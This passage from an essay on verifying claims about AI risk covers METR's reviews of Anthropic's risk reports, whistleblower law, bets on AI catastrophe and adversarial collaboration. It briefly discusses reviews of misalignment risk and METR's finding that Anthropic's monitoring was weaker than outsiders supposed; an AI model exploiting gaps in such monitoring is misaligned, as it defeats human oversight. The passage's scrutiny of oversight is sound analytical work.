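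METR reached its best-known verdict under older, weaker terms. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked entirely from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have blocked or censored the review but did neither. METR changed some wording after hearing from the company, but none of its conclusions. It agreed that the risk was low but criticised the reasoning and evidence behind that claim. Examples missing from the public version also led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would have supposed, which no poll or open letter could have revealed.

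A deeper investigation shows both the benefits and the drawbacks of access. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that between 12 August and 29 October, METR saw benchmark scores for unreleased models and internal training metrics, and interviewed researchers. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models. Most of its team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, though 1.3 or three times would not have surprised them. Anthropic had told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below two, and it thought a higher figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators.

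But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors. That reason is plausible, but a company with something to hide would also give it. Brinsa quotes METR's admission that readers have to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". Embedded evaluators therefore replace trust in the company with trust in the evaluator, which is an improvement only if the evaluator is independent.

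In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026), SE Gyges thinks METR is not one. Gyges quotes METR's statement that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some AI company employees. Accountants would have to withdraw from auditing people they had lived with or dated, and Gyges thinks METR would probably have to withdraw under the same rules. Gyges also objects that METR has too few staff, and that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has.

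That last objection is the most serious, because METR can do this work only while companies give it access. Fear of losing access would reduce the credibility of an evaluator's praise more than that of its criticism. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 10% chance that a company's models are dangerous. An independent evaluator would publish an alarming report 80% of the time if the models were dangerous and 10% of the time if they were not. An evaluator that depends on the company for access suppresses half of its alarming reports, so it would publish one 40% of the time if the models were dangerous and 5% of the time if they were not.

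| | Listener's probability after an alarming report | After a reassuring report |
|---|---|---|
| Independent evaluator | 47% | 2.4% |
| Evaluator that fears losing access | 47% | 6.6% |

METR's criticisms of Anthropic should therefore carry full weight even with readers who share Gyges's suspicions, while its agreement that the risk is low should carry less. METR criticizes Anthropic fairly often. In May, METR (2026) said that an earlier Anthropic report did not adequately support its claim that the risk from automated research was very low. In November, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the risk from the company's July models had been low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

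A legal right of entry would remove much of the problem, since a company cannot threaten to shut out an inspector it has to admit. But that right alone would not supply competent inspectors. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, told TechCrunch that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access. A repeatable test also allows a second evaluator to find the first one's mistakes.

### Protecting people who speak out

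Employees see things that outsiders don't know to ask about. The economists Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004, and found that employees had exposed 17% of them and auditors 10%. In health care, where the law often lets a whistleblower keep part of the money the government recovers, employees exposed 41%, compared with 14% in other industries. Rewards seem to encourage employees to report fraud, but a reward for reporting an AI danger would also give them a financial interest in raising alarm.

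Bans on non-disparagement clauses address the kind of paid silence that Kokotajlo refused. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind asked for more than such bans in an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They wanted an anonymous way to raise concerns with boards, regulators and independent experts, and the freedom to go public if no such process existed. They pointed out that ordinary whistleblower laws mostly cover illegal acts, whereas many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated.

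California's SB 53 partly fills that gap. It protects employees who reasonably believe that their company's work poses a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety through a catastrophic risk, or that the company has violated the act. They may tell the state attorney general, federal authorities, or managers and colleagues with power to act. The company may not punish them for reporting or use a contract to stop them. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and keep those who use it informed.

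The protection covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents, so an engineer who trains models and notices something alarming may not be covered. It also does not cover talking to a newspaper. Jacob Coxon, who worked on pretraining and publicly made a general accusation of gambling with lives, would have gained little from it. The law is better suited to someone who knows that a particular test result is false. Outsiders can check such a report much more easily than an opinion about extinction.

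### Forecasts and bets

Speakers can also make their forecasts easier to check by specifying an event, a date, a probability and somebody else to judge the result. Companies' promises need the same details. The dispute over the July models shows why an outside judge matters, since a company that alone decides whether it has crossed its own threshold can always decide that it has not.

A bet adds a penalty for being wrong, but someone who bets on extinction cannot collect if they win. In 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan and Eliezer Yudkowsky avoided this problem by having Caplan, the sceptic, pay first. He gave Yudkowsky $100, and Yudkowsky must repay $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI has not ended the world by 1 January 2030.

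This is really a loan that the borrower need not repay if everyone is dead. Let p be the borrower's probability of extinction by then and i the yearly interest rate, after inflation, at which they could otherwise borrow. Over 13 years the bet is worth taking if

(1 − p) × 200 < 100 × (1 + i)¹³

A borrower who could otherwise get a loan at 2% interest should accept the bet only if he puts the probability of extinction above 35%. If his alternative is 5%, a probability of 6% is enough, and if it is more than about 5.5%, he should take the money even if he is certain the world will survive. Outsiders therefore can't infer his belief from the bet unless they know his finances. The sum was also too small to hurt either man.

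Unlike bets on extinction, bets on lesser disasters can be collected, but they need careful wording. The astronomer Martin Rees bet Steven Pinker $400 that bioterrorism or a biological accident would cause a million casualties in a single event starting by the end of 2020. Covid-19 then killed millions of people. Rees was right if the virus escaped from a laboratory, but investigators have not been able to establish whether it did.

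### Adversarial collaboration

In an adversarial collaboration, opponents design a study together. It can succeed when data they both accept can answer the question. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who popularised the term, had found that happiness stops rising above a certain income, while Matthew Killingsworth had found that it keeps rising. With Barbara Mellers as referee, they reanalysed Killingsworth's data and reported in 2023 that happiness levels off only among the unhappiest fifth or so of people.

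In 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute ran an eight-week project in which people worried about AI argued with sceptics, but the participants had no such data to examine. The gap between the two groups' median estimates of the chance of an existential catastrophe shrank by only a fifth, almost entirely because the worried group lowered its estimate. At the end, that group's median was still about 170 times the sceptics'.

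The project failed to produce agreement, but it weakened the common explanation that each side has simply never listened to the other. The participants spent weeks reading and answering each other's arguments, and the sceptics still thought catastrophe very improbable. The project also gave listeners a list of events to watch for, which a television debate does not.

The two groups were closer when the institute asked about a wider range of very bad outcomes from AI over the next thousand years. The sceptics' median probability was 30% and the worried group's was 40%. Much of their disagreement was about how soon the harm would come and whether it would include extinction, rather than about whether AI is dangerous.
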